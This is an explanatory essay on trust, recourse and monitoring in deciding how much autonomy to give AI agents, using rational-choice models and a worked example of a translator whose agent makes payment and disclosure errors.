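# Trust as Reliance Without Recourse: How Much Autonomy to Grant AI Agents

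## What trust, reliance and recourse mean when the agent is an AI

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages or spending money. Anyone who uses one has to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning how far it may act without a person approving or directing each step. People usually treat this as a question about trust. On one view, rooted in rational-choice theory, trust is reliance without recourse, meaning the part of a person's dependence on someone or something that no remedy would make up for after a failure. On this view, the autonomy a user grants should depend on the harm she can expect, weighed against the remedies she would have afterwards.

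Suppose a self-employed translator gives an agent access to her email and business bank account so that it can answer routine messages and pay invoices while she works. In one week it pays a printer's invoice twice, pays a forged invoice for $2,000 into an account that the forger empties the same day, and attaches one client's confidential contract to a message for another client, who reads it. She can ask the printer to return the second payment and will probably get it back. The $2,000 is gone, though her bank or the company that sold her the agent may cover the loss. She can't undo the disclosure of the contract.

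The translator is the *user*, the person who gives the agent its task. The business that deploys the agent and sells it to her is the *operator*, and the company that built the underlying model is the *developer*. Sometimes one firm is both operator and developer. The client whose contract leaked is a *third party*, because the agent's action affected him but he had no part in the decision to use the agent.

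Reliance is the least disputed of the terms. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, in which relying on X to do something means acting on the supposition that X will do it. X can be a ticket seller, a microwave or the tide. Reliance does not require belief, because a person can plan around something while doubting it will happen. The translator relies on the agent when she spends the morning translating and leaves the invoices to the agent, since her plan works only if the agent performs as she expects.

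### Monitoring before, recourse after

She can protect herself at two different moments. *Monitoring* means checking or approving the agent's actions before or while they happen, and it lowers the chance of harm. *Recourse* means any remedy available once something has gone wrong, and it lowers the loss. A little notation keeps them apart. Let *p* be the probability of a failure, *L* the loss it causes, and *r* the recovery share, the fraction of the loss that she expects recourse to restore after allowing for its costs and its chance of failing. Her residual expected loss is then

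*p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

To use invented figures, if the agent has a 2% chance of paying a forged $2,000 invoice in a given month, and she expects to recover three quarters of the money (*r* = 0.75), her residual expected loss is 0.02 × 0.25 × $2,000, or $10 a month. Approving large payments herself might halve the probability and bring the loss down to $5. A better refund promise that raised *r* to 0.875 would have the same effect. But approvals take up her time every week, whereas she chases a refund only after a failure. For the leaked contract, *r* is close to zero, so a better refund promise would not help, and she would have to monitor the agent or keep confidential files away from it.

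Preventing an agent's mistakes and having recourse after them overlap in two ways. First, recourse requires some checking. Reading a bank statement at the end of the month doesn't prevent a mistaken payment, but a user who never notices the payment can't reclaim it. Second, the prospect of recourse can help prevent mistakes, because an operator that must refund errors has a reason to sell an agent that makes fewer of them.

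Recourse comes in three kinds, each available to different people. *Undoing* reverses the action itself. The user can cancel a payment that has not yet left the account, and the operator can restore a deleted message if it kept a copy. Often, though, only someone else can undo the action, as when the printer has to send the money back. The developer, usually the least directly involved, can change the model so that the error does not recur, but this does not reverse the first error. *Irreversible harm*, such as the leak, is harm that no later action can undo, even if someone pays for it.

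*Compensation* pays for the damage without reversing the action. The user may have a claim against the operator or her bank, while the client whose contract leaked may have one against her. The operator may in turn be able to recover money from the developer. The value of these claims depends on contracts, liability law and insurance.

A *sanction* penalizes whoever is responsible. The translator can cancel her subscription, the operator can switch to another developer, and the client can take his business elsewhere or complain to a regulator. Sanctions are useful because they influence what the sanctioned party does next time, but they don't give the victim anything back. They need a target that has something to lose, which in practice means a person or a firm. *AI-mediated recourse* is any kind of remedy that an AI system carries out or decides, such as an automated rollback or a ruling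 on a refund claim.

### Levels of autonomy

How much monitoring the translator does depends partly on the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role each design leaves to the user. At level 1 the user is an "operator", meaning here the person driving the work, not the business deploying the agent. She makes the plans and the agent helps on request. At level 2 she is a collaborator who divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent plans and works over long stretches and comes back to her for preferences and feedback. She can pause it or ask for changes, but she may not be able to take over the work herself. At level 4 she is an approver, and at level 5 an observer.

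Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day in the background without supervision, while a far more capable one can stop to ask before every step. The translator could therefore use one agent at two levels, observing as it handles routine email and approving its payments. The level does not capture recourse. Two agents may both pay invoices at level 5, where the user only observes. If one uses a method that lets her reverse a payment for a month and the other uses transfers that are final within seconds, she stands to lose far more with the second.

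### Two readings of "reliance without recourse"

The phrase "trust as reliance without recourse" is a summary of a position, not a quotation, and it is ambiguous. It could mean that people need trust only where they have no recourse, or that to trust is to rely without recourse.

The condition that trust means relying without recourse is close to common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* begins with the idea that we wouldn't need to trust if performance were guaranteed. Recourse differs from a guarantee because it makes up for the loss after a failure instead of preventing the failure. The argument extends to recourse only if trust requires vulnerability, as most philosophers of trust believe. A person with a complete remedy then has nothing at stake, just like a person with a guarantee. Complete remedies are rare, because even a full refund arrives late and takes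 effort to get.

The readings differ on whether trust depends on the user's state of mind. If the translator has no recourse and hands over her bank account in dread because she is desperate to meet a deadline, the condition reading implies that she needs trust and may well not have any. The identity reading implies that she trusts the agent with everything in the account, despite her dread. If instead the operator refunds every error in full and she feels great confidence in the agent, the condition reading allows that she trusts it, though she doesn't need to. The identity reading implies that she doesn't trust it, because she has full recourse.

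The identity reading is more useful for deciding how much autonomy to grant. It treats trust as reliance to the extent that no recourse covers the possible loss, so trust comes in degrees and a user can estimate it without examining her feelings or the agent's. It also fits the sociologist James Coleman's analysis of placing trust as a kind of bet. It does depart somewhat from ordinary speech, since the frightened translator would hardly say that she trusts the agent. But Simpson (2023) argues in *The Value of Trust* that speakers stretch a root notion of trust to fit many situations, so there are several forms of trust and no single attitude for a definition to capture. On that view, a stipulated sense is harmless if it stays fixed, though it settles nothing about the other senses.

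### Goodwill and betrayal

The most influential rival account comes from Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s brought trust into modern moral philosophy. For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, which makes it fitting to feel betrayed, and not just disappointed, when they fail you. If an alarm clock fails to ring, its owner may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. On this account, the translator only relies on her agent, so her anger at it after the bad week is like anger at a broken clock. She may still trust the people at the operator who have access to her mail.

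Baier's account and the recourse sense agree more often than one might expect. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) retells Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff decently because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but they do not trust him. Baier would say this is because he has the wrong motive. On the recourse sense, it is because the women have legal recourse and so need little trust. The two accounts disagree about another stock example, the people of Königsberg, who are said to have timed part of their day by Immanuel Kant's walk. Kant owed them nothing, and they had no remedy if he stayed in bed. For Baier this is reliance without trust. The recourse sense has to call it trust, which is odd even if the amount is small because a missed walk would have done them little harm.

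Betrayal raises a further difficulty. Suppose the operator's staff read the translator's private mail for amusement and the company then compensates her generously. Has recourse covered her loss? A defender of the recourse sense can answer that her loss includes the betrayal, which money does not make up for, so *r* was never 1. That seems right, but a defender who says this concedes that Baier has identified something a calculation in dollars would leave out.

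The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to defining trust in terms of goodwill. One is that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill. The other, from Richard Holton, is that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Neither objection shows that trust can extend to machines. They have mostly led philosophers to look for a different human motive, such as a sense of obligation or moral integrity.

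### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Another tradition contrasts trust with checking. In a later passage that Ferrario quotes, Baier says that trust reduces the need for supervision and audits, and complains that more of these, along with "threats, sanctions and coercion", simply replace it. Her list mixes monitoring (supervision and audits) with recourse (sanctions), which we need to keep separate when we apply these ideas to AI. Simpson also groups the two when he observes that reliance based on trust needs neither monitoring nor enforcement, and so saves the unproductive work of guarding people.

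Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, build on the opposition between trust and monitoring. They treat trust as a property that a relation of reliance has in degrees, and construct mathematical functions that relate the level of trust to the costs of monitoring. Ferrario, who traces the opposition through Partha Dasgupta and Arnon Keren as well as Baier, adds that the level also rises with the gain a person confidently expects. In his example, a lung specialist uses an AI system to read X-rays. Hospital rules require the doctor to run certain checks on it however well it performs, but his trust can still grow as his confidence does. On this account, all reliance involves some trust, and the trusted thing need not have a mind.

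On the monitoring account, therefore, the translator trusts her agent a good deal if she lets it pay invoices without looking, and less if she approves each one. The recourse sense can reverse both conclusions. If the operator refunds every mistaken payment, she trusts the agent with almost nothing, even if she leaves it alone all month. If payments are final and she approves each one at a glance, she monitors constantly but still trusts the agent with whatever she fails to notice. To decide how much autonomy to grant, she needs to know both how much attention the agent saves her, which the monitoring account measures, and how much she could lose, which the recourse sense measures. The possible loss should determine where she stops.

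### Can anyone trust an AI?

Ryan thinks that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He lists five components of trust between people: confidence in the trustee, belief in the trustee's competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and the right sort of motive. He argues that AI can meet the first three but not the last two, because it feels nothing towards the person relying on it and is not a fit subject of blame. "Rational" accounts of trust require only the first three, so Ryan concludes that they are really accounts of reliance. He would say the same of the recourse sense of trust. On his view, the translator relies on the agent, and if she trusts anyone, it is the operator, the developer or the people who work for them.

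Ryan confines his argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks, and an agent that runs someone's correspondence and accounts fits that description less neatly than the systems he had in view in 2020. Greater ability would not answer his objection, though, because it concerns feeling and responsibility. He also has a practical worry that talk of trustworthy AI lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. This is a worry about recourse, because if the translator comes to think that "the agent" wronged her, she may not ask who owes her $2,000. The recourse sense of trust partly guards against that mistake, since she cannot work out how much she is trusting the agent with until she knows who would pay.

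Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, replies that the concept of trust is partly ours to design, and that we should ask which version would serve people best. He proposes four tests for any candidate. It should separate trust from mere reliance, explain how trust can be rational and support cooperation, make sense of the feelings that follow a breach, and account for distrust. He finds that if everyone used one concept consistently, neither the versions restricted to full agents nor the wider ones would be clearly better. Ryan fears that people will instead mix the two, extending the word to machines while keeping expectations that fit only persons. Viehoff doubts that this confusion is common, and cites evidence that people willing to rate an AI's trustworthiness are no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible.

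Viehoff's own argument for the wider concept is about distrust. If an AI is not the kind of thing people can trust, they can't distrust it either; they can only decline to rely on it. Viehoff thinks people need distrust, the stronger attitude, towards technology that large companies more or less force on them, though he admits that the effects of changing the concept are hard to predict. He sees some reason to favour a middle position like Philip Nickel's, in which a person trusts a system when she gives it discretion over something she values and expects it to do its job, while any blame goes to its designers. The translator trusts her agent in this sense once she connects the bank account.

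The recourse sense of trust does well on the first two of Viehoff's tests and badly on the third, for the reasons Baier's account makes clear. It does give distrust a definite meaning. For example, a translator distrusts an agent she relies on every day if she lets it pay invoices only by methods she can reverse and keeps it out of her contracts folder.

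## The rational-choice model of how much autonomy to grant

How much work the translator should hand over depends on how reliable the agent is, how much time it saves her and how much she would permanently lose if it failed. Rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour as people pursuing goals based on what they expect to happen, gives a rule for weighing these factors. The sociologist James Coleman devoted a chapter of *Foundations of social theory* (1990) to relations of trust. He had already stated the rule in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay for the 1981–82 yearbook of a Berlin research institute.

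### Trust as a bet

In one of the essay's examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, on a Friday afternoon. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager telexed a bank in Amsterdam, which promised the shipyard its money within minutes, and nobody signed a contract.

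Coleman points out that the manager's trust was an action and not just a feeling of confidence. The manager put the bank's money at the shipowner's disposal, which let the shipowner do something he could not otherwise have done. If the shipowner repaid, Hambros would be better off than if it had refused him, and if he defaulted, it would be worse off. Like a gambler, someone in that position needs to know how likely he is to win and how much he would win or lose.

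Let *G* be the gain if the trustee performs and *L* the loss if he doesn't, both compared with not relying on him at all. Since *p* already stands for the probability of failure, let *q* = 1 − *p* be the trustee's reliability. Relying pays on average when the expected gain, *q* × *G*, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − *q*) × *L*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *q*) × *G* gives Coleman's condition:

*q* / (1 − *q*) > *L* / *G*.

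The left side is the odds of success. Solving for *q* gives a minimum reliability of *L* / (*G* + *L*). The manager needed to be about 91% sure of repayment if he expected the favour to bring Hambros £20,000 of future profit, and 99% sure if he expected only £2,000.

The rule assumes that the person deciding neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, and that she knows the possible gain, the possible loss and the chance of each. Coleman admits that she often won't know these. The manager knew exactly what Hambros could lose, had only a rough idea of the future business at stake, and had to guess whether the shipowner would pay. The translator is worse placed in one respect, because a leaked contract has no face value she could use to measure the loss, as a forged invoice does.

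### Adding recourse

Coleman's formula has no separate term for remedies, but it takes one easily. If recourse restores a share *r* of the loss, the translator stands to lose only (1 − *r*) × *L*, and the minimum reliability becomes

*q\** = (1 − *r*)*L* / (*G* + (1 − *r*)*L*).

Suppose that each batch of invoices the agent handles saves her $50 worth of time, and that a failure costs $2,000, as the forged invoice did. With no recourse, she should let the agent work on its own only if its reliability exceeds 97.6%. If she expects to recover half the loss, the threshold is 95.2%, and if she expects to recover nine tenths, it is 80%. The drop from 97.6% to 95.2% means she can accept almost twice as many failures. As the unrecovered loss grows, the threshold approaches 100%, which is why the model has difficulty with irreversible harm.

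An 80% threshold should seem suspiciously low. An agent that fails on one batch in five saves her an average of $40 a batch and causes an average of $400 in losses. She breaks even only because she bears $40 of those losses and others bear $360. Whether that makes sense depends on the kind of recourse. If her bank can cancel a wrong payment before it leaves the account, most of the loss never occurs, and the low threshold is right for everyone. If the operator compensates her, the operator bears the loss instead. An operator that has to cover $360 a batch will charge for it, and a high charge brings *r* back down, because *r* is what she recovers after the costs of recourse. Even at full price, the refund promise may be worth having for someone who dislikes risk, as most people do when the sum is large.

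Compensation also depends on who owes it. In Coleman's story, the Amsterdam bank was willing to pay out because Hambros stood behind the debt. Coleman calls Hambros's role that of a guarantor, as distinct from an adviser, who vouches for someone but loses only credibility if the advice proves wrong. A reviewer who recommends an agent to the translator is an adviser and can change the translator's estimate of *q*. An operator that promises refunds is a guarantor and raises *r*, but only as far as the translator can count on it to pay, so she now places part of her trust in the operator instead of the agent.

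### Autonomy or approval

Coleman's condition compares relying on the agent with not using it. The translator could also use the agent but approve each step, which would make her an approver rather than an observer in the terms of Feng and colleagues.

Suppose the agent fails on 2% of batches. Approving every step takes $20 of her time per batch and catches 80% of the failures, so that 0.4% get through. A failure that she catches costs her nothing further but brings no gain either. Her average net benefit per batch is then:

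| Recovery share (*r*) | Minimum reliability (*q\**) | Full autonomy | Step-by-step approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% | $9.00 | $21.00 |
| 0.5 | 95.2% | $29.00 | $25.00 |
| 0.9 | 80.0% | $45.00 | $28.20 |

In the top row the agent's reliability of 98% just passes Coleman's test, yet she does better to supervise it. Passing the test is a reason to use the agent, and whether to leave it alone is a further question. Approval is worth its cost *c* when

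*c* < *p* × *k* × (1 − *r*) × *L*,

where *k* is the share of failures that she catches. With these figures, approval pays as long as she expects to recover less than 37.5% of a loss.

Approval can also make an agent worth using when it is not good enough to use alone. If the failure rate were 3% and she had no recourse, full autonomy would lose her $11.50 a batch on average, while approval would still earn her $16.50. But the benefit depends heavily on *k*. If she gets bored and checks less carefully, catching 30% of failures instead of 80%, approval at the original failure rate costs $20 and prevents only $12 of expected loss, even if she has no recourse.

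She can treat payments differently depending on their size. Suppose each payment has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, and checking it takes a dollar's worth of her time and catches 80% of errors. With no recourse, she should check payments above $625 and let the rest through. If she expects to recover half of any loss, the limit rises to $1,250, and if she expects to recover nine tenths, it rises to $6,250. A spending limit is therefore a rough way of applying the model, and it should change when the refund terms change.

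Another of Coleman's examples shows the same habit in ordinary life. A farmer's hay baler broke down with rain on the way, and a second farmer, who had never met him, baled the field for the price of the fuel. The second farmer was betting an afternoon's work and possible damage to his machine on the chance of help in some future emergency. He reduced the risk of damage by driving the baler himself.

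Spot checks fall between requiring constant approval and requiring none. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, treats trust as a way of saving the work of checking. His framework, Promise Theory, models people, machines and software as agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour. The receiver of a promise should check more often the less trustworthy she judges the other party to be. Burgess assumes that the work of checking rises with the square of its frequency, so a shortfall in trustworthiness four times as large justifies only twice as many checks. He bases this relationship on an analogy with kinetic energy, not on data, so its exact form deserves little weight. The framework's term for the risk that the receiver is prepared to accept is more useful. The more risk she accepts, the less often she needs to check, and recourse allows her to accept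 more.

Burgess offers little support for recourse. Under his "Downstream Principle", a user whose provider breaks a promise has only her own policy to blame, because she could have arranged other providers. This is sound advice about preparing for failure, but as an account of who should bear the loss, it omits any duty the provider owes her. Burgess treats culpability as a separate matter for norms and law.

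### Sanctions that make a trustee more reliable

So far *q* has been fixed for a given agent. With a human trustee, *q* depends on recourse, because people behave differently when they have something to lose. Recourse against a human therefore reduces the loss from a failure and also makes failure less likely.

Game theorists following Partha Dasgupta and David Kreps model the problem as a game in which one player decides whether to trust and the other then decides whether to honour the trust. If they play once and cheating pays better, a purely self-interested trustee cheats. The other player foresees this and refuses to trust him, which leaves both worse off than if he could be relied on. Repeated play can change the result. Suppose the translator hires a human bookkeeper who earns $200 a month working for her and could steal $2,000 once before she dismissed him. If there is a 95% chance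 each month that she will still need him the next, he can expect 19 more months of work, worth $3,800, which is more than he could steal. If the chance is 90%, he can expect only nine more months, worth $1,800, so he does better by stealing. A 30% chance of a $1,000 fine would make honesty the better choice again, because it cuts the expected gain from theft to $1,700.

The political theorist Russell Hardin called this pattern encapsulated interest. The trustee takes the other person's interests into account because doing so serves his own, usually because he wants the relationship to continue. Faulkner (2014), in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, quotes Hardin's list of possible motives, which includes money, emotional ties, and the trustee's reputation with other people.

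Faulkner doubts that this describes trustworthy people. A trustworthy man who keeps an inconvenient appointment will explain that someone was depending on him, not that he wanted the relationship to continue. Montaigne left a servant in full charge of his purse, believing that such open trust would oblige the man to be honest. Faulkner, who takes the example from Jon Elster, argues that the obligation would have vanished if Montaigne had done it simply to make the servant behave. In the translator's calculation, a high *q* is welcome whatever its source, but the source affects when it might fall. A bookkeeper who is honest only for the sake of future fees becomes a risk in what he knows to be his last month, whereas one who is honest because she depends on him does not.

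Recourse can raise *r*, *q* or both. Cancelling a payment raises only *r*. A fine paid to the state may raise *q* but gives the victim nothing. A refund from the operator can raise both. If the agent fails on 2% of batches and the operator refunds 90% of each $2,000 loss, refunds cost the operator $36 a batch on average. It would then gain by spending up to $18 a batch to halve the failure rate. If the translator's bank paid the refund instead, the operator would have less reason to make improvements.

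### Can a sanction reach an AI agent?

When the translator's agent pays a forger, the agent has no fees to lose. She can revoke its access to her account to protect the next payment, but the threat of revocation would deter the agent only if it cared about keeping that access. People disagree about whether any AI system has such interests, and a user who relied on the threat would be assuming that her agent does.

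Most of the failures she worries about are also errors, and threats do little to prevent errors. The agent paid the forged invoice because it failed to recognize the forgery. *On Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about people. The writer doesn't suspect their mother of dishonesty but discards most of the news she repeats because she can't reliably tell which stories are true. Threatening to punish her for mistakes would not give her that ability.

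Training can make penalized behaviour rarer, but the developer has to do it, usually before the agent reaches the user, and needs a reason to take the trouble. The repeated game is therefore between the translator and firms. She has little leverage on her own, because one cancelled subscription hardly matters to a large company. Firms have more reason to respond if many customers leave together or a regulator steps in.

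Coleman saw a danger in suddenly withdrawing trust, because the trustee often needs the resources that trust brings and can perform worse without them. For example, a developer that loses half its customers after a scandal has a strong reason to fix its agent but less money to do it.

Sanctions work only if people know whom to sanction. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital record with an ownership entry that names the human responsible for each agent. The owner issues a separate delegation credential that gives the agent permission to act. This credential expires automatically after a limited period, and the owner can revoke it early if the agent misbehaves. Revoking it can stop further harm, while the ownership entry helps people find someone to hold to account.

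That person is the agent's human owner, who may well be the translator in this example. Such a record would help the client whose contract leaked by leading him to the translator. It would not by itself give the translator a claim against the developer, although the developer is better placed than she is to make the agent more reliable.

### Learning from a track record

Coleman thinks the trustee's reliability is often the least well known of the three quantities in his formula. People can improve their estimate by gathering information, and he argues that they do so to move it well away from the point where the decision could go either way. More information is therefore worth most near that threshold. If the translator needs 80% reliability and already has good evidence of 98%, further testing is unlikely to change her decision.

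Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate reliability from experience. It initially treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so the first estimate is one half. After *n* successes and no failures, the estimate is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With no recourse, the translator would need 39 clean batches to reach her threshold of 97.6%, which would take nine months of supervision at one batch a week. If she expected to recover half of any loss, she would need 19 clean batches. If she expected to recover nine tenths, she would need only three, which would take three weeks.

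If the fortieth batch goes wrong, the estimate falls to 95.2%, and she needs another 40 clean batches to return to 97.6%. This seemingly harsh result follows from a threshold at which one failure cancels out the gain from 40 successes.

She can learn faster if she looks at how the agent works as well as at its results. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who holds several hypotheses about how an AI system works inside. Her trust rises with the probability that the system will meet a specific standard, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She revises those weights by Bayes' rule as she watches the system or hears it explained.

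Suppose the translator considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the agent compares each invoice's bank details with earlier ones and handles 99% of batches correctly, or it doesn't and handles 90% correctly. She therefore starts with a 94.5% estimate that it will handle a given batch correctly. Twenty clean batches would raise her estimate to 97.8%. She could raise it further in an afternoon by sending the agent a fake invoice with a changed account number. If an agent that compares details would flag the change nine times in ten, and one that doesn't would flag it one time in ten, a single flag raises her starting estimate to 98.1%. This gain depends on her hypotheses being roughly right, and the agent might fail for a reason that neither includes.

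Zahedi and colleagues call a person's level of trust appropriate when the probability she assigns to success equals the true one. A less exact estimate can still lead her to the right decision about autonomy. A translator who thinks a 98% reliable agent is 90% reliable will choose correctly if her threshold is 80%, but will wrongly refuse to use it unsupervised if her threshold is 97.6%.

A track record is also evidence only about conditions like those that produced it. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, describes lending a car to a friend who had earned his American licence in a quiet suburb. In San Francisco the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Kearns still lets the friend borrow the car near home but now goes with him in the city, and expects to relax that rule as he improves. Similarly, if an agent has paid 39 batches from familiar suppliers,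 that is little evidence of how it will handle a stranger's invoice. Some of the evidence also stops applying when forgers change their methods or the developer replaces the model.

Other people's experience can shorten the wait, provided it is first-hand. Coleman recalls that in Columbia's sociology department in the early 1950s, students' reputations among the faculty would climb quickly and then collapse. The professors had little contact with the students and relied on one another's opinions, so each took a colleague's second-hand praise as confirmation of his own. The reputation collapsed when one of them saw the student's actual work. Similarly, forty enthusiastic users of an AI agent who all started from the same review have not supplied forty independent observations.

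The price of recourse also gives information about how reliable an agent is. *On Trust* suggests asking people whether they would insure a claim they have just made, and expects many of them to become less confident at once. An operator that offers to refund 90% of a $2,000 loss for $5 a batch will lose money if the agent fails on more than about 0.28% of batches. The operator may accept a loss to win customers, but the customer should worry if it refuses to offer the refund at any reasonable price.

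### Agents that delegate to other agents

The model so far has one person and one agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, covers networks in which agents break a job into parts and pass them to other agents or to people. It argues that existing methods rely on simple rules of thumb, which cope badly with changing conditions and unexpected failures. In its framework, delegation is a series of decisions that assigns tasks, transfers authority and responsibility, sets the boundaries of each role, makes the intent clear and includes ways of establishing trust between the parties. The framework applies to both human and AI delegators.

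Such chains make the threshold harder to meet. If the translator's agent has one agent read the invoices, a second match them to orders and a third pay them, and each is independently 98% reliable, the chain succeeds 94.1% of the time. That is too low for her unless she can recover more than half of a loss. Chains are also harder to supervise, because Burgess calculates that if every intermediary has to give assurances to the others and to the final recipient, the cost grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. He observes that in practice people often give up tracking it all and choose to trust.

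*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no choice with a number, the degree of delegation, which a system learns to adjust to the context. The paper contrasts this with protocols in which people write the rules for handling failure in advance. Adjusting the degree to the context fits the rational-choice model, in which the right amount of autonomy varies with the stakes and the odds. But if the operator trains it only on the operator's own losses, the system will grant too much autonomy wherever the user or a third party bears the damage.

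*SBD* also includes a formal method for dividing responsibility for an error among the agents in a chain. This could help engineers find the fault and could be useful evidence in a dispute. But even if the method assigns 60% of the blame to the second agent, the translator still needs a person or firm behind that agent with the means and the duty to pay compensation.

### Is calculated trust still trust?

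The economist Oliver Williamson objected in 1993 to calling any of this trust. On his view, someone who weighs odds and payoffs is taking a calculated risk, and calling it "trust" only adds confusion. He would reserve the word for close personal relations in which people do not calculate. Coleman partly agrees, since he says the decision has the same elements as a bet.

Williamson is right that the formula isn't specific to trust. It would work equally well for deciding whether to plant a crop before a frost. The recourse sense of trust adds a distinction between the part of the risk that a remedy would cover and the part that it wouldn't, and the translator needs that distinction whatever she calls it. His worry about the word is still fair, because people relax around those they trust, and an operator that advertises a "trusted" agent may hope that its customers will stop calculating the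 risk.

Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, in which one person depends on another and expects him to perform, from affective trust, in which she also expects her dependence to motivate him. Affective trust does not require believing that he will succeed. In Richard Holton's example, which Faulkner uses, a shopkeeper leaves a new employee in charge of the till after learning that he has a conviction for petty theft. She may feel that she ought to trust him, and her trust may give him a reason to be honest. Coleman's condition fits this case poorly because trusting the employee changes the odds that he will be honest. This problem mostly disappears with an AI agent. Giving it the bank password does not make it better at spotting forgeries, so the translator needs to get predictive trust right.

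Chae (2023), in *Trust and Contingency Plans*, argues that preparing a punishment can itself damage trust. Abby asks Andy, who is always late, to promise that he will be on time for dinner. When he promises, she adds with a smile that if he is late he will be paying. Andy is hurt, and Chae thinks he has reason to be, because Abby has treated his promise as evidence about what he will probably do, while a friend would have accepted it as settling the matter. Similarly, Bianca presents her fiancé with an agreement under which he would owe her $1 million if he were unfaithful. Chae says that she separates her future from his and prepares to do well at his expense. Both women want a trusting relationship but weaken it by protecting themselves in these ways, even if Andy arrives on time and the fiancé stays faithful.

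The argument has little force when applied to the agent itself, which has made no promise as a friend and, on any ordinary view, is not insulted by a spending limit. It has more force when applied to the people around the agent. If the translator told a colleague of many years that she had drawn up a list of penalties in case he misused her files, he might well take offence, and he might take less care afterwards. The sanction would then lower *q*, whereas Hardin's account predicts that it would raise *q*. Chae's argument is about what trust requires, so experiments are needed to find out whether people really respond this way.

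Chae also allows much of what a careful user would do. She contrasts Bianca with a couple who agree on how they would divide their property if the marriage ended. Neither is threatening the other, and Chae leaves open whether their plan conflicts with trust. Refund terms that the translator and the operator settle at the start are more like the couple's agreement than Bianca's. Handing a bank account to an AI agent is also surely unfamiliar, and Chae adds that in unfamiliar or especially risky situations, thinking about how a friend might fail may be consistent with trusting her, because the two have not yet worked out what they owe each other.

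*On Trust* challenges the definition more directly, by making recourse part of trust. Its best guess is that by "deciding to trust" Alice, people mean entering an implicit contract with her. They will believe what she says, but if it turns out to be false, they will be angry and probably punish her. Because she knows this, she has a reason to be truthful, which gives them a reason to believe her. If that is right, trust can't be reliance *without* recourse, because it depends on people's readiness to retaliate.

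The conflict is smaller than it looks, because retaliation is only a sanction and doesn't recover the loss. Someone who believes Alice, loses $2,000 and then refuses to speak to her again is still $2,000 short. In the model's notation, the threat of retaliation may have raised *q*, but *r* stayed at zero, so the person was trusting Alice with the whole sum. A comment under the post comes closer to the recourse sense of trust. In security engineering, a "trusted" component is one that can break the system's guarantees, however anyone feels about it. In the comment's example, trusting Alice with the cookie jar means putting her in a position to leave it unguarded.

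The post's writer mostly rejects the implicit contract as a way of dealing with people. Some people can't keep their side of it, many others don't realize they have entered into one, and proving a breach takes work. The contract also gives Alice a reason to hide mistakes she discovers. Firms face the same problem, since an operator that pays a penalty for every error it reports has a reason to report fewer. A heavier penalty for concealing an error than for making one would give the operator a reason to tell the translator.

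## Irreversible harm and losses too large to compensate

The model so far assumes that a grant of autonomy is a single bet, that the person granting it knows the odds, that someone can afford to pay the recoverable share of a loss, and that the loss falls on her and has a price. Each of these assumptions is harder to defend for AI agents. Relaxing them one at a time mostly reduces how much autonomy she should grant.

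### Being able to withdraw a grant

Suppose a firm can use an agent for two years. There is a 90% chance that the agent is sound and earns the firm $10,000 a year, and a 10% chance that it is defective and costs the firm $80,000 a year. The firm learns which it is from the first year's work.

If the firm must commit for both years, it expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 a year, or 2 in total. If it can withdraw the grant after a year, it still expects 1 from the first year, but it will continue only if the agent is sound, so it expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the second year and 10 in total. Being able to withdraw is therefore worth 8, although it recovers none of the 80 lost in the first year if the agent is defective. It also means the firm needs to be only 80% sure that the agent is sound before it starts, rather than 88.9%.

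Economists first worked out this kind of value for wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) studied irreversible choices, such as developing a tract of land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. The owner can develop now or wait, and waiting reveals what the land will be worth in each use.

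The firm would be in the landowner's position if it had to sign an irrevocable contract but could first spend a year watching how the agent performed for others. It would earn 2 by signing now, or nothing this year and 9 next year by waiting. An analyst who ignored what the firm would learn by waiting would value waiting at only 1 and would sign now. Fisher defines option value as the difference between these two values of waiting, 9 − 1 = 8, and notes that it does not depend on risk aversion. Since the firm can learn by waiting, it should sign now only if the chance that the agent is sound exceeds 94.1%.

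Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for firms deciding when to build a factory. They compare the right to postpone with a financial option to buy a share. Fisher argues that their option value is formally the same as the environmental one, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. The environmental version measures how much learning adds to the value of waiting, which is 8 here. Dixit and Pindyck's version measures the net advantage of waiting, which is 9 − 2 = 7.

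*Metis AI* (2026) applies both theories to deciding which tasks people should hand to AI, and argues that ordinary expected-value reasoning neglects the value of keeping a choice open. This criticism is slightly misplaced, because every figure above is an expected value. People neglect the value of keeping a choice open when they treat a series of decisions as a single decision.

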